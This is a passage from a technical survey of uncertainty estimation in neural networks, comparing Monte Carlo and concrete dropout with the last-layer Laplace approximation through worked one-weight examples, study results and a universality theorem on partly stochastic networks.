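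Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, they trained networks on noisy data around a constant value of 0.5. When the last layer had an adjustable constant, training set all the weights to zero and the constant to 0.5, so the spread disappeared and the network appeared certain. Without the constant, the same data gave a spread that depended on the dropout rate. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when the outputs vary widely in size, because later nonlinear layers can weaken the link between size and spread.

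Gal and Ghahramani's results on carbon dioxide measurements do not all fit the simple formula. Networks with tanh units, whose output is bounded, ended up with almost the same spread at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, although the spreads had differed early in training. Larger networks can adjust their weights in ways that a single layer cannot. In the same tests, the spread far from the data kept growing with ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, but stayed bounded with tanh units. Gal and Ghahramani relate this difference to the different Gaussian processes that the two kinds of unit approximate.

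Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the approximating family itself, because the only possible draws are the trained weights with some of them set to zero. For a model with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 resulting functions. The true function was not among them, so the approximation gave it a probability of zero. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because any finite set of functions would almost certainly not contain the true one. Their stronger objection is that the positions of the draws are an artefact of the design. In the one-weight example, one run in ten returns zero, although the data give no reason to think the weight might be zero.

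### Between and beyond the data

In the one-weight example, the dropout variance at least grows with x², as the exact variance does. In general, model uncertainty should be larger wherever data are missing, even in a gap between observations where the predictions are no larger than elsewhere. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025), Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested whether dropout behaves this way on simple regressions with a known answer.

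Djupskås and colleagues compared a dropout network with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a Markov chain method instead of using a simple approximation. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For the data, they drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a curve made of a sine wave and a random quadratic. The inputs lay between −1.3 and 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, or 0.2 in a harder version.

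The Gaussian process, the Bayesian network and the dropout network all predicted the curve better with more points. The 95% intervals of the first two were narrow near the data, wider in the gap and wider again beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, and in places they were narrower away from the data than near it. More noise widened the dropout intervals, which the formula for a linear layer would not predict, but they still did not widen in the gap. Networks trained from four random starting points predicted different curves, but their intervals all showed the same pattern.

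A test with two inputs had the same outcome. The training points surrounded a circular hole, which contained ripples that were absent from the training data. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points, had a high variance inside the hole. The dropout network needed 10,000 points to fit the region around the hole about as well. Its variance was the same inside the hole as outside, even though its errors inside were large.

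Combining dropout networks trained from several random starts produced intervals that did widen in the gap, because the networks disagreed most where they had no data. Training the networks without dropout made the profile look even more like the Bayesian ones. The useful variation in this experiment therefore came from retraining, and the dropout masks added little.

The experiments used small networks on smooth curves with fixed settings, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more tests are needed before anyone rejects the method altogether. Gal had found somewhat wider dropout intervals over the missing sections of the solar record, so the spread does not always stay flat where data are missing. But those intervals were also far too narrow, and neither study supports treating the dropout spread as a reliable sign of missing data.

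### Tuning the rate

The simplest answer is to tune the dropout rate p. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the rate trades interval width against coverage, so one can use held-out data to find the rate that gives the stated coverage. In practice, people often tune for something else, such as accuracy, and the most accurate rate need not be the best calibrated. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search in which rates between 8% and 18% gave the best accuracy, and uses 12.5%.

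The dropout rate also has to be tuned again for each application. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of language models answering mathematics questions, the best of three rates varied between models and datasets. Four of the five models needed a higher rate on the hardest set of questions than on the other two.

When the dropout rate is tuned on validation data, the width of the intervals comes from that data and not from the variational argument. The rate needs tuning again if the amount of data changes. Changing a single rate mostly widens or narrows all the intervals together, so it is unlikely to help when the intervals fail to widen across a gap in the training data.

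### Learning the rate with concrete dropout

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept much of the objection in *Concrete Dropout*. They write that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its model uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which soon prevents it from fitting the data. They call this a "degeneracy" and say that the rate has to fall to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity. Their method learns a separate rate for each layer by gradient descent.

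For this the loss needs a term that ordinary dropout can ignore. Per training example, the loss is the average NLL plus, for each layer,

(1/N) [ ½ l²(1 − p)‖M‖² − K·H(p) ], with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the layer's squared weights and K is the number of units that feed it. The entropy H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards one half. The NLL is usually smaller at a lower rate, because masks disturb the fit. The entropy term is divided by N, so its effect on the rate weakens as the dataset grows. When the rate is fixed, H(p) is constant and does not affect training.

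A mask of zeros and ones has no useful derivative with respect to p, so Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. They draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

z = sigmoid( [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t ),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. They then multiply the unit by 1 − z. With p = 0.1, a u of 0.5 gives a z of almost exactly 0, which keeps the unit, and a u of 0.95 gives 0.999, which all but removes it. Only values of u near 0.9 give something in between. As in reparametrised sampling from a Gaussian head, the randomness is all in u, so gradients can pass through to p.

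In a test on a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, the learned rates started near 0.5 with 10 points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The spread of the runs fell too, and the estimated noise approached its true value. So the spread now responds to the amount of data, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the one-weight example, with the noise variance and the prior precision both set to 1, minimising the loss over both the weight and the rate gives

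p = 1 / (1 + exp(2N²/(N + 1))).

After one observation, the dropout rate p is 0.27. After nine, it is about one in eleven million, so the dropout variance is practically zero while the exact variance is still 0.1. The rate collapses because removing the only input worsens the fit so much. In the straight-line test, by contrast, each hidden layer had 1,024 units, and the rates were still high after 10,000 observations. The entropy term is proportional to the number of units, so the learned rate depends on the network's width as well as the data. Osband and colleagues also note that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

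Learned dropout rates did not always beat hand-tuned ones. After a final adjustment of the noise level, learned rates gave a lower NLL than tuned ones for the energy efficiency of buildings (0.84 against 1.48), but a higher one for the strength of concrete (3.12 against 2.82). On the Boston housing data the two were almost equal. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that the uncertainty still comes from one rate per layer and random masks, not from a distribution fitted to each weight.

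Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, obtained a more favourable result with networks trained to imitate simulations of a car's steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The 90 simulations varied the thickness of two components. Chavare used 85 for training and five for testing. The dropout network had 25 layers with learned dropout rates, all starting at 0.10, and made 50 runs per test case. He compared it with a deep ensemble of ten networks with the same architecture, trained without dropout from different random starts. For both methods, he checked how often the simulated position of one point on the beam, at 101 moments during the crash, fell within two standard deviations of the predicted mean.

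| | Concrete dropout | Ten-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Coverage (about 95% expected) | 100% | 42% |
| Width of the band, by test case | 12.6–15.3 mm | 2.4–11.1 mm |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |

The ensemble was more accurate, but its bands were far too narrow. In two of the five test cases, nine of its networks predicted nearly the same wrong curve, and coverage was only 5% and 6%. The simulations are deterministic, so the bands had to cover only the networks' own errors, which the dropout bands did in every case.

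This is good evidence that an ensemble can be overconfident, but weaker evidence that the dropout bands are calibrated. Coverage of 100% may mean that the bands are too wide, and the 505 moments come from only five curves, so they are far from independent. Band width was also a poor indicator of which cases were difficult. The worst-predicted case had the widest band, but the best-predicted one had a wider band than two cases with larger errors.

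Learning the rates did not remove all manual choices. Chavare set the weight of the entropy term to 0.001 instead of deriving it from the number of examples, N, and the noise level. The rates ended between 0.078 and 0.143, not far from where they started. The spread still depends on this weight, since a different value could have led to different rates and so to different bands. Setting the weight by hand in concrete dropout also gives up the automatic decrease with N that was the theoretical reason for learning the rates.

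### Dropout as an ensemble with shared weights

MC dropout can also be interpreted without the Bayesian claim, as averaging the predictions of an ensemble. Each mask selects a smaller network, and all these networks share their weights, so the ensemble takes only one training run. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) mentions this interpretation as a motivation for training separate networks instead. Le Folgoc and colleagues give a related Bayesian description, in which dropout makes a single best estimate of the weights and draws the masks from a prior that the data never update, although one could also fit the mask probabilities.

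This interpretation does not rely on a posterior to justify the method, and the averaged prediction can be judged by its accuracy. The average is often slightly more accurate than the full network with dropout turned off. In *Uncertainty Quality*, averaging 100 runs of an image classifier lowered its error from 7.95% to 7.71%, and most of the gain came within the first 20 runs.

With this reply, there is no longer any reason to expect the spread to have the right size. Networks that share their weights can easily make the same mistake, and in the experiments by Djupskås and colleagues their predictions did not differ more where data were missing. The spread therefore needs to be checked and rescaled on held-out data, unless the network is trained on a score computed from several masked runs, in which case training also improves the spread.

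## The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation produces a Gaussian distribution over a neural network's weights, using only the trained network and the curvature of its loss. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value, the worse other values fit the data, and the more precisely the data determine that weight. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) traces the approximation to a method for approximating integrals that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in 1774. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

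### From the curvature of the loss to a Gaussian

Let θ be all the weights and L(θ) the training loss, which we assume is the negative log-likelihood of the training data plus weight decay. Weight decay is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior, up to a constant, so exp(−L(θ)) is proportional to the posterior. The weights θ* that minimise the loss are therefore also the most probable ones, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

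Near the minimum, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Substituting the expansion into exp(−L(θ)) gives

p(θ | data) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)),

which is a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹.

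At a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, H⁻¹ is a valid covariance with positive variances. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) has a minus sign in front of the inverse, which would make the variances negative. The minus sign is correct only if H contains the second derivatives of the log posterior, which is minus the loss.

In the one-weight example, the loss is ½w² + ½ Σ (yₙ − w)², up to a constant. Its second derivative is N + 1, so the variance of the weight is 1/(N + 1), or 0.1 after 9 observations and 0.01 after 99. These variances are exact because the loss is quadratic.

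A deep network's loss is not quadratic, and its posterior can have many peaks. The Gaussian describes only one of them. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls this approximation a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate around one trained solution".

### Restricting it to the last layer

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so even a small network with 100,000 weights has a Hessian with ten billion entries. The last-layer version keeps all the earlier layers at their trained values. Let φ(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer, often called features, with an extra 1 for the constant. The network's prediction is then w·φ(x), where w contains the last layer's weights. With noise variance σ² and prior precision λ, the curvature is

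H = (1/σ²) Σ φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ + λI,

and the predictive distribution is normal with

mean w*·φ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x) + σ².

The first term of the variance is model uncertainty and the second is data noise. In the one-weight example, φ(x) = x, so the variance is x²/(N + 1) + 1, which matches the exact solution.

Computing this mean and variance requires one run of the network and no random samples. To sample a prediction, one draws w from its Gaussian, multiplies it by φ(x) and adds noise.

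For given features and squared-error loss, the method is Bayesian linear regression. Magnani, Krämer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approximate Bayesian Neural Operators* that it is also equivalent to Gaussian process regression. They applied it to neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, such as the forces on a system to the solution of its differential equation. The last layer of the architecture they used is already linear.

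By this formula, the predictive variance rises when an input activates hidden units that were inactive in training. Suppose that λ is 1 and that one hidden unit was zero on every training example. The data contain no information about the weight leading out of that unit, so the weight keeps its prior variance of 1. If a new input drives the unit to 3, the unit adds 3² × 1 = 9 to the predictive variance. But if the hidden layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the two inputs get the same variance.

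### Sampled weights and linearised networks

When all the weights are uncertain, the method needs another approximation. Write J(x) for the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. For squared error, the exact Hessian is

H = (1/σ²) Σ J(xₙ)J(xₙ)ᵀ + (1/σ²) Σ (f(xₙ) − yₙ) ∇²f(xₙ) + λI.

The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the middle term, which takes a lot of computation and can make some curvatures negative. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) note in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that, with weight decay, the remaining curvature is positive in every direction, even at weights that are not a minimum.

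Leaving out that term has the same effect as replacing the network with a model that is linear in its weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)·(θ − θ*).

A linearised prediction also uses the linearised model for new inputs, which gives a normal distribution with variance J(x)ᵀH⁻¹J(x) plus the noise variance. The more obvious approach, drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the original network with them, can give poor results. It takes the covariance from the linearised model but the predictions from the original network.

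A two-layer version of the one-weight example shows how this goes wrong. Let the prediction be uvx, with a prior precision of 1 on both u and v, and 9 observations at x = 1 that average 2. Training can end at u = v = 1.37, where the prediction at x = 1 is 1.89. A small increase in u with an equal decrease in v leaves the product almost unchanged, so the data add nothing to the Gauss–Newton matrix in that direction, and the variance there stays at its prior value of 1. Larger moves in that direction lower the product. The linearised prediction for the noise-free value has a mean of 1.89 and a variance of 0.108. Weights drawn from the same Gaussian and put through the actual network give a mean of 1.40 and a variance of 0.61.

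Daxberger and colleagues credit Alexander Immer and colleagues with this explanation. Weber and colleagues compared linearised predictions with predictions from sampled weights, using a small network fitted to a noisy sine wave. With all the weights uncertain and the settings tuned for the lowest NLL, linearised predictions scored 0.51 and sampled weights scored 3.44. Saiapin and Batselier (2026), in *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines*, studied a different kind of model, which multiplies several sets of weights together, and found that linearised predictions were consistently better on their four test datasets.

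This conflict disappears in the last layer because the output is linear in that layer's weights. ∇²f is therefore zero, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the exact Hessian, and the linearised network is identical to the original. If only v is uncertain in the two-layer example, both kinds of prediction give a mean of 1.89 and a variance of 0.105.

### Class probabilities

A classifier's last layer returns logits, raw scores that a further function turns into probabilities. With two classes, one logit f is enough, and the probability is sigmoid(f). The curvature becomes

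H = Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ + λI,

where pₙ is the predicted probability for training example n. An example with a probability of 0.5 counts with a weight of 0.25, and one with 0.99 with a weight of only 0.0099. If the network is almost certain about all its training examples, most of the variance therefore comes from the prior precision.

For a new input the logit has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v = φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x). The predicted probability is the average of sigmoid(f) over that distribution, which has no closed form. The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with a normal cumulative distribution of almost the same shape, for which the average has an exact formula. This leads to

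p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) ).

A logit of 4 gives a probability of 98% if it has no uncertainty, but 87% if it has a variance of 9. A probability of 50% stays at 50%, so with two classes the predicted class never changes.

With more than two classes, the usual extension of the probit approximation divides each logit by its own factor and then applies the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. This ignores correlations between the logits. Alternatively, one can draw sets of logits from their joint Gaussian, apply the softmax to each set and average the results. Daxberger and colleagues judged the probit approximation the best choice for the last layer, taking computation into account, although sampling was sometimes better at detecting unfamiliar images.

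The approximation also limits the confidence of ReLU networks far from the data. There, the logit grows roughly in proportion to the input, so an ordinary network becomes practically certain. With the Laplace approximation, the logit's standard deviation grows in proportion too. Multiplying the logit of 4 and its standard deviation of 3 by ten gives a probability of 89%, and larger factors barely raise it. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Kristiadi and colleagues (2020) with showing that this minimal Bayesian treatment reduces overconfidence. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to more than two classes in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*.

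### What the method assumes about training

The derivation requires the loss to be a negative log-likelihood. Squared error is one, for normal noise with constant variance, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A score computed from samples, such as the energy score, generally is not, so its curvature cannot be directly interpreted as the precision of a posterior.

The scale of the loss matters too. Software usually averages the loss over the N examples and minimises something like

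(1/N) Σ ½(yₙ − f(xₙ))² + ½α‖w‖².

Multiplying this by N/σ² turns the first part into the negative log-likelihood, so the weight decay α corresponds to a prior precision of

λ = Nα/σ².

With 10,000 examples, a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ and a noise variance of 0.25, λ is 4. Leaving the factor N out of the curvature multiplies the variance of the model uncertainty by 10,000. Many people apply the method to networks whose weight decay does not match the assumed prior and noise. They then use the trained weights in place of the MAP estimate, a substitution that *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* describes as common.

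The noise variance enters the prediction twice, once as the added noise and once in the curvature. In the one-weight example with 9 observations, the predictive variance at x = 1 is

σ² + 1/(9/σ² + 1).

With the correct σ² of 1, the predictive variance is 1.1. If the network has fitted the noise in its training data, its training errors are very small, and estimating σ² from them might give 0.01. The predictive variance would then be 0.011, about a hundred times too small. Estimating σ² from errors on held-out data avoids this. *CLAPS* (2025) uses a learned noise variance that depends on the input.

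Finally, the expansion assumes that the gradient is zero at the trained weights, but early stopping usually ends training before it reaches zero. If the trained weights are θ, with gradient g and Hessian H, the quadratic approximation has its minimum at θ − H⁻¹g. In the one-weight example with 9 observations, if training stops at w = 1.5, the gradient is −3 and the curvature is 10, so the exact minimum is 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. The usual method still centres the Gaussian on 1.5, which gives the correct variance of 0.1 but a mean that is too low by almost one standard deviation.

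If training stops early, the Laplace approximation is centred away from the posterior mode. For a last layer trained on squared error, solving the linear regression on the features exactly corrects this. In deeper layers, the curvature also depends on where training stopped, and the Gauss–Newton matrix guarantees a valid covariance there but does not correct the centre. Early stopping also limits the size of the weights, so the weight decay setting no longer describes all of the regularisation, which is another reason to choose the prior precision after training.

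### Tuning the prior precision

The simplest way to choose λ and σ² is to keep the trained weights, try a range of values for both in the formula for H, and pick the combination with the lowest NLL on validation data. The trained weights are then generally no longer the MAP estimate for the chosen prior. In the one-weight example with 9 observations, the centre should move from 1.8 to 0.17 when λ is 100, but tuning λ after training leaves the centre at 1.8 and changes only the width.

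The prior precision λ has the most influence where data are scarce. In the one-weight example, raising it from 1 to 10 almost halves the variance of the weight after 9 observations, from 0.1 to 0.053, but reduces it only slightly after 99, from 0.0100 to 0.0092. Validation examples that resemble the training data may therefore be of little help in choosing λ for unfamiliar inputs. Daxberger and colleagues mention that some researchers add unfamiliar data to the tuning set for this purpose.

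A second method needs no validation data. It chooses the settings that make the training data most probable when the prediction averages over all weights drawn from the prior. This probability is the marginal likelihood, and the Laplace approximation provides an estimate of it:

log p(data) ≈ −L(θ*) − ½ log det(H/2π),

where L includes the constants of the likelihood and the prior. A very high λ makes the trained weights improbable under the prior. A very low one spreads the prior over weights that would fit the data badly. In the one-weight example with 9 observations averaging 2, the best value is 0.26, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1.97, so a weight near 2 is typical under that prior.

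Weber and colleagues tried both criteria on their noisy sine wave. The table shows the NLL of the linearised predictions.

| Tuned settings | Criterion | Last layer | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior precision | Marginal likelihood | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Prior precision | NLL | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Prior precision and noise | Marginal likelihood | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Prior precision and noise | NLL | 0.45 | 0.51 |

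For the last layer, tuning the noise variance as well made far more difference than the choice of criterion, although part of the gain may come from switching from grid search to gradient descent. This is only one small demonstration, but it is consistent with the double role of the noise variance. Weber and colleagues say that tuning on the target metric often gives better predictions, while the marginal likelihood takes less computation.

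The prior can also be tuned during training by alternating between updating the weights and updating λ. Daxberger and colleagues found that this worked reliably only when all the weights were treated as uncertain. When they already had a well-trained network, they got better results by applying the Laplace approximation to the last layer afterwards.

The same prior precision does not always suit both training and prediction. Saiapin and Batselier found that their curvature matrices seemed to have some very small eigenvalues, whose inverses produced excessively large variances. A higher prior precision would have removed these small eigenvalues but could also have pushed the trained weights towards zero. When inverting the matrices, they therefore left out the directions whose curvature fell below a threshold, which they chose by cross-validation.

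### Uncertainty about the hidden layers

The main objection to the last-layer version is that it treats the features as known. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as a limitation, along with the single Gaussian peak. Rodemann and colleagues call the restriction to the last layer a different modelling choice, not a general solution to uncertainty in a whole network.

In *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) proved that restricting the approximation to any subset of the weights gives an average predictive variance no higher than that of the full linearised version, and that adding weights to the subset never widens the gap. This is because fixing the other weights amounts to conditioning the Gaussian on them, which cannot raise its variance. In the two-layer example the gap is small, with a variance of 0.105 for the last layer alone and 0.108 for both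 layers.

They also tried two methods for finding better subsets of weights. One picks the weights with the largest average squared gradients. The other starts with twice as many candidates and then accounts for interactions between them. They tested the methods on a network with 98,801 weights that predicts the release year of a song, and on image classifiers with up to 1.7 million weights. New subsets of about the same size as the last layer matched the full Laplace prediction at least as closely as the last layer did.

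Differences were larger in a decision problem. In each of 16,000 rounds, an agent saw a random point in a disk and chose one of five options. In the outer 9.75% of the disk, one option gave a reward of about 50. All other choices, there and elsewhere in the disk, gave about 1. The agent drew a possible reward for each option from the predictive distribution and chose the option with the highest draw, so it needed useful uncertainty estimates to discover the rare large rewards. Regret is the total reward lost by not always making the best choice. The network had 11,001 weights, and the results are averages over 25 runs.

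| Uncertain weights | Number | Regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43,299 ± 7,147 |
| Last layer | 101 | 30,266 ± 6,573 |
| Last 500 weights | 500 | 30,556 ± 7,943 |
| Largest gradients | 100 | 38,177 ± 6,905 |
| Largest gradients | 500 | 8,212 ± 355 |
| Largest gradients, refined for interactions | 100 | 21,569 ± 5,895 |
| Largest gradients, refined for interactions | 500 | 8,617 ± 575 |

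With about 100 weights, the differences were within the variation between runs. With 500, the new methods were clearly better. The choice of weights also mattered, since the last 500 weights did no better than the last layer alone. This is good evidence that the last layer can miss uncertainty that matters for exploration.

The other tests are weaker evidence against the last-layer approximation because they mainly measure its distance from the full Laplace prediction, which is also an approximation. Raha and colleagues also fixed the prior precision at 1 for every method, although tuning it can compensate for a general underestimate of the uncertainty. In the two-layer example, setting λ to 0.5 for the last layer gives exactly the same variance as the full version at every x. But tuning λ cannot help if the last-layer approximation puts the uncertainty at the wrong inputs.

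*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared the last layer with full linearisation and found no practical difference. The theory covers networks with random weights, in the limit where layer width and the number of examples grow together. Full linearisation had a higher marginal likelihood only when the examples greatly outnumbered the units in a layer, and in the paper's experiments this advantage disappeared after training.

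Using only the last layer gave a lower NLL than using all the weights on seven of nine regression datasets, although several of the gaps were within the variation between runs. The clearest gap was on the song data that Raha and colleagues also used, where the NLL was 0.40 with the last layer and 0.65 with all the weights. The two studies used different procedures, but this result suggests that a prediction closer to full Laplace is not always better. Wilson and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by having it classify film reviews. A wrongly classified review had a higher variance than a correctly classified one 82% of the time with the last layer and 84% with all the weights, a difference within the variation between runs.

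Wilson and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that model uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves. Full linearisation covers only small changes around one trained network, whereas a network trained from another random start may learn quite different features. Deep ensembles include such differences, and they performed best in the paper's own image tests wherever they were computationally feasible. The earlier literature is also unclear. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues as evidence that a last-layer method performs comparably to a fully Bayesian network, while Gillis and Trappenberg cite it for the finding that dropout in the last layer recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble.

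Eschenhagen and colleagues evaluated a compromise that applies the last-layer approximation to every member of an ensemble and averages the predictions. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then tested them on photographs of house numbers and on images from CIFAR-100, a related set with other categories. "Detection" in the table is how often a random unfamiliar image got lower confidence than a random familiar one.

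| | Confidence, familiar images | Confidence, house numbers | Detection, house numbers | Detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.2% | 77.5% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.1% | 60.5% | 93.6% | 90.8% |
| Ensemble | 96.1% | 62.8% | 95.4% | 91.3% |
| Ensemble with last-layer Laplace | 93.8% | 52.3% | 96.2% | 92.0% |

The last-layer approximation lowered confidence on house numbers about as much as the ensemble did, but the ensemble distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones better. Separately trained networks therefore provide information that the curvature of one network's last layer does not. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, but it required training several networks. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) similarly builds its confidence intervals by adding the variation between ensemble members to each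 member's last-layer uncertainty.

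## Which distributions each method can represent

A Gaussian output head returns one normal distribution for each output value, so it cannot represent two separate peaks. Suppose a river is equally likely to stay at its normal level or rise to 2 metres above it. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 1 metre above normal and a standard deviation of 1 metre, so its density is highest midway between the two possible outcomes. The last-layer Laplace approximation has the same limit in regression, where its predictive distribution is also normal.

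Dropout is more flexible. Each mask gives one output value, so the predictive distribution is a finite mixture, which can be skewed or have several peaks. For example, if two hidden units add 1 and 3 to the output when the mask keeps them, and the dropout rate is 0.1, the output is 4 with probability 81%, 3 with probability 9%, 1 with probability 9% and 0 with probability 1%. A Gaussian with the same mean (3.6) and standard deviation (0.95) would put about a third of its probability above 4, the largest value the dropout network can output. Adding Gaussian noise replaces each of the four values with a normal curve centred on it.

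A layer of 32 units has more than four billion possible dropout masks, but more masks do not necessarily give more varied shapes of output distribution. If the output is a sum of many small contributions of similar size, its distribution is nearly normal by the central limit theorem. Skew and separate peaks require a few units with large effects, or later layers that transform the masked units nonlinearly. Bülte and colleagues point out that the exact distribution of their dropout network is unknown, and that understanding it better might allow coverage guarantees.

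### Dependence between outputs

In a hypothetical temperature forecast for 100 grid points, each point has a standard deviation of 1 °C and the errors are perfectly correlated, so the whole region turns out warmer or colder than expected. The variance of the regional average is the sum of all 10,000 covariances divided by 100². Every covariance is 1, so the average also has a standard deviation of 1 °C. A Gaussian head draws a separate z for each point, which sets the covariances between different points to zero. Only the 100 variances remain, so the variance of the average is 100/10,000 and its standard deviation is 0.1 °C.

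| | Perfectly correlated | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the regional average | 1 °C | 0.1 °C |
| Chance that the average is more than 1 °C above its mean | 16% | practically zero |
| Chance that at least one point is more than 2 °C above its mean | 2.3% | 90% |
| Standard deviation of the difference between two points | 0 °C | 1.41 °C |

Drawing each point independently makes the predicted distribution of the average far too narrow and the predicted probability of a local extreme far too high. At each point, independent and correlated draws have the same distribution, so the average CRPS and the coverage are the same for both forecasts.

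Real errors are rarely perfectly correlated, but weak correlation is enough to cause trouble. If every pair of points has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/100.

With ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.33 °C, still more than three times what independent sampling reports.

Using a single z for the whole field would fix this example, but it would make every pair of points perfectly correlated in every forecast. A head could instead return a full covariance matrix, which for 100 points has 5,050 separate entries. Training the usual head on the energy score, as Bülte and colleagues do, does not capture dependence between points, because the head cannot represent it.

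### Drawing whole functions

In the last-layer Laplace approximation, one draw of the weights w determines the noise-free output w·φ(x) at every input. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′ is φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x′). In the one-weight example, each draw is a straight line through the origin. After 9 observations, the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 have variances of 0.1 and 0.4 and a correlation of 1. Many neural operators apply the same last layer at every grid point, so a single draw of w gives a coherent field.

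The method captures correlations between predictions at different points only in the model uncertainty. It usually draws the noise independently at each point, so it misses any correlation in the data noise.

A dropout mask held fixed across inputs also gives one function. In the one-weight example with a dropout rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 are 2 and 4 when the mask keeps the input and 0 and 0 when it drops it. Drawing a new mask for each input produces the pair 2 and 0 in 9% of cases and the pair 0 and 4 in another 9%, although no single mask gives either pair. This raises the variance of the difference between the two outputs from 0.36 to 1.8, a change that checks on single predictions will not detect.

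Whether dropout uses the same masks for every input matters when someone combines predictions. In active learning, a model helps to choose which unlabelled examples a person should label next. A common method scores each example by how much its label would reveal about the weights, then selects those with the highest scores. If the collection contains near-copies of an image, this can select several of them, because each is informative alone. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) instead scores the whole batch jointly, so a second copy adds little. This requires using the same dropout masks for all the images. With a fresh mask for each image, two copies would look like independent sources of information.

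On a collection of handwritten digits with three noisy copies of each image, separate scoring did worse than picking images at random, while joint scoring still worked well. Without the copies, the network typically needed 90 labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy with joint scoring and 120 with separate scoring. These results compare the two ways of scoring and don't isolate the effect of using fixed masks instead of fresh ones. Kirsch and colleagues let the masks vary for separate scoring because the extra noise usually improved the selection.

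When the output is a field, the choice of units to mask also affects how neighbouring points vary together. If the network has hidden units at every grid point and each gets its own mask entry, neighbouring points vary partly independently, even within one run. Bülte and colleagues therefore added dropout to the part of their network that works with spatial frequencies. Each frequency extends over the whole domain, so removing one changes the output everywhere in a coordinated way.

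### A universality theorem and its conditions

A network can represent almost any predictive distribution with very little randomness, if the randomness enters early enough. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* using generators, which are functions g(η, x) that turn standard normal noise η and an input x into a draw from the right distribution for x. For a normal distribution, μ(x) + σ(x)η is a generator. For any other single output value with cumulative distribution F, a generator can return the value whose cumulative probability under F equals Φ(η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.

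The theorem says that if a continuous generator exists, then for any tolerance ε and any bound B there is a network f with

‖f(η, x) − g(η, x)‖ < ε

for all inputs x in a closed and bounded set and all noise with ‖η‖ ≤ B. The network has to meet these conditions:

- The noise variables are Gaussian and independent of the input. In the architectures that Sharma and colleagues consider, there are at least as many of them as output values.
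- The noise enters before the final layer.
- Alongside the noise, enough deterministic units carry the input forward without loss. With ReLU units this takes two per input, because x = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0).
- A later layer can be as wide as necessary, and its activation function is not a polynomial.

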